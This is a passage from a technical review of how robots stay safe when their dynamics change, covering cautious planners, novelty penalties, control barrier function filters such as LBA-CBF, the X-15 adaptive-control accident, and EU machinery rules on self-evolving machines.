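| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
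| Frozen Lake, 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 0.9 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.11 |

When the ground became more slippery, cautious planning prevented many falls. When moves became perfectly reliable, the ordinary planner did best, even though its model was outdated. RATS scored zero, presumably because it avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Caution made little difference on the Bridge because no route there is safe.

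A later benchmark from the same laboratory ranked the cautious planners differently. When Keplinger and colleagues changed the probability on Frozen Lake to 0.8 without notice, RATS scored 0.97 and ADA-MCTS scored 0.49. On the Bridge, with the probability at 0.4, RATS scored −0.98, the lowest of any planner tested. The two studies calculate rewards differently, so their scores are not comparable, but neither kind of caution is clearly better.

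ADA-MCTS also appears to guard only against outcomes that the old model allows. If the gripper has started to drop boxes on the floor, which is impossible under the old model, the worst case ADA-MCTS plans for is a harmless slip.

### Staying close to familiar states

A novelty penalty makes plans more expensive when they lead to states unlike those in the training data. Jing and Boularias train a second network to compress and reconstruct the latent states from the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so the planner adds the reconstruction errors to the cost of a plan:

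cost = distance from the goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors)

The weight w is hard to choose. In the cloth-moving task, w = 0.25 reduced the distance from 9.2 to 5.4, but w = 0.375 reduced it only to 8.2. For the pile of granules, w = 0.125 gave a slightly worse result than no penalty. With so few scenes, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

After a change, the penalty can steer the robot towards danger. If oil covers the floor of an aisle the robot uses every day, the penalty is still lower there than in a clean aisle the robot has never visited. The robot could judge familiarity using only data collected after the change, but then every state would be unfamiliar at first and the penalty would give no guidance.

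### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the planner unchanged and corrects individual commands. Many filters use a control barrier function h, a number that is at least zero while the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Before a command takes effect, the filter predicts the next state and requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now)

With α = 0.1, the robot may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step. If the planner's command would use more, the filter replaces it with the closest command that stays within this limit.

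For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the rack minus the stopping distance. When the robot in the braking example applies its brakes, h is 0.5 m according to its model, but the true value on the wet floor is −0.23 m. A filter with the same model would therefore have allowed the robot to drive past the last point where it could stop before the rack.

Some filters allow for errors up to a fixed size. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that their guarantees depend on someone specifying that size properly. Small errors are normal on hardware. In tests of *ORN-CBF* (2025) on a ground robot, h occasionally fell slightly below zero because of model error and sensor noise, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions.

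*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the disturbance from data instead. A four-legged Unitree GO2 robot had to cross a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. It consistently slid out of the permitted corridor when its filter assumed no disturbance. It succeeded in four of five runs with a filter based on 5,000 steps of data from the same course, which a robot would not have when it first encounters such a ramp.

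A guarantee for each step also weakens as the run gets longer. In the paper's simulations, each step had to be safe with a probability of at least 90%, which guarantees only a 12% chance that 20 steps are all safe, though the actual results were much better. Guaranteeing a 99% chance over 20 steps would require a failure rate of at most about one in 2,000 steps. The filter would need about 22,000 samples for this instead of 113, by one of the paper's formulas.

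### Filters that identify the new conditions

AL-Sunni and colleagues' filter, LBA-CBF, estimates the new conditions while the robot moves. In their simulation, it ranked 11,341 candidate models with different winds, drag and payloads every 20 milliseconds, based on how well they predicted the last five movements. It can then use only the best model, or require each command to be safe under that model and all others that predict almost as well.

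The simulated drone carried an unknown payload and had to pass five gates while the wind repeatedly reversed. Each filter made 26 flights.

| Filter | Flights without a collision | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |
| Worst case within fixed limits | 100% | 0% |
| Three adaptive filters | 62% to 88% | 92% to 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case filter avoided collisions only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds. Caution may not be the only reason it climbed, because that filter appears to have lacked the condition that let the others tilt the drone around obstacles. LBA-CBF also had an advantage over the adaptive filters because its models, unlike theirs, included the payload.

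LBA-CBF also did better than a fixed model in hardware tests. A small Crazyflie drone flew past an obstacle eight times while a fan pushed it sideways. It stayed within the safety limit every time with LBA-CBF but crossed it six times with a fixed model. A model racing car with LBA-CBF completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones, but crashed on both with a fixed model. Since the researchers had fitted the fixed model to rubber tyres, the crash on rubber suggests that the model was poor even without a change of tyres.

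AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the robot safe under four main conditions. The bank must always contain a model at least as conservative about safety as the true dynamics, and the filter must not exclude that model. Some command must satisfy all the remaining models. The change must not put the robot in a state where the proof no longer holds. The theorem does not specify how many models to keep, because that depends on the true dynamics, which are unknown.

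Data from gentle driving cannot show whether a floor is wet or dry. A filter that keeps every plausible model would therefore require the longer stopping distance needed on a wet floor, while one that uses only the best-fitting model might assume the floor is dry. In simulation, keeping more models increased the drone's median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. All the hardware tests used only the best-fitting model.

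### When adaptation is the hazard

Domberg and Schildbach point out that an agent using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Suppose a gripper now slips on eight lifts in ten, and the robot measures the new rate with 100 test lifts, as CLaP would. If one slip in 50 breaks a box, the fault causes about 1.4 extra broken boxes during the test, 20 times as many as it causes before a CUSUM alarm. Testing with dummy boxes would avoid this damage, but a car that learns from skidding how to corner has to be trained somewhere it can skid harmlessly.

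A false alarm can also lead the robot to replace a good model with a worse one, much as the simulated walker did worse when it discarded old data in an unchanged world. The robot can reduce this risk by keeping the old model until the new one predicts fresh data better.

Adaptation can destabilise a vehicle. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3, a NASA rocket plane with an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

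The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to an error. They have to move much further in thin air than in dense air to produce the same force. The MH-96 kept the gain as high as possible until it detected signs of instability. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

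The trouble started about a minute after launch, when an experiment on the wingtip disturbed the electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and then went out of control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet, near Mach 5. The aircraft came out of a spin at 118,000 feet in an inverted dive. NASA says Adams had a good chance of recovering from the dive, but within seconds the MH-96 was driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The oscillation prevented the MH-96 from reducing the gain as the air became denser, and 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

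Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but they do not blame the accident solely on the MH-96. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good despite signs of malfunction. Adams also switched to manual control without disengaging the MH-96. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. A fallback controller can fail in the same way if the adaptive system stays engaged.

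The MH-96 adjusted a gain rather than relearning a transition model, so the comparison is only partial. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* also reports that the MH-96 had been useful on earlier flights. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, later reproduced the failure in simulation and proposed an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness.

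### Deciding that adaptation is finished

Domberg and Schildbach's system ends retraining when its signals settle. This shows that the robot has stopped improving, but it may still be unsafe. Domberg and Schildbach therefore recommend thresholds that suit the task, such as whether the robot can keep its balance.

The amount of testing should depend on what the robot will do next. It takes 50 minutes of lifts without a breakage to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one lift in 100 breaks a box, and more than eight hours to show that fewer than one in 1,000 does. Removing restrictions gradually makes sense. For example, the robot could resume cardboard deliveries first, while people handle the glass until the robot has done more tests.

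A second fault can also go unnoticed while the detector sets a new reference, so some of the caution should outlast the retraining.

### What the rules say about relearning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 under its corrected text and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, manufacturers must assess the risks of foreseeable changes in its behaviour. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and must be correctable at any time. The regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if they could lead to a hazardous situation.

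The strictest rules apply to machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. An independent body must help assess these systems before they are sold. A warehouse robot that relearns its routes and lifts could avoid this assessment if a separate, fixed system detects people and stops the wheels. If the robot relearns the braking model that triggers the protective stop, the learned part performs a safety function.

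A change after sale can also count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs additional protection. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. This rule assumes that a person or company made the change, so it fits poorly when a robot retrains itself. A manufacturer that wants to allow relearning in the field would therefore do well to specify in advance what the robot may relearn, within what limits, and which tests it must pass before using the result.

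Robot safety standards mostly address the protective functions around a controller. The two parts of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, set requirements for industrial robots and for their installation. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It requires the brakes to stop the truck within the range of its person-detection system, accounting for load, speed, friction, slope and wear.

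A truck validated for a certain stopping distance can safely use a learned model to brake earlier when the floor seems slippery. If it used the model to brake later because the floor seemed to have more grip than the engineers assumed, it would lose the margin that the validation established. A cautious design would therefore let the robot tighten its own limits but let only people relax them beyond the validated values.
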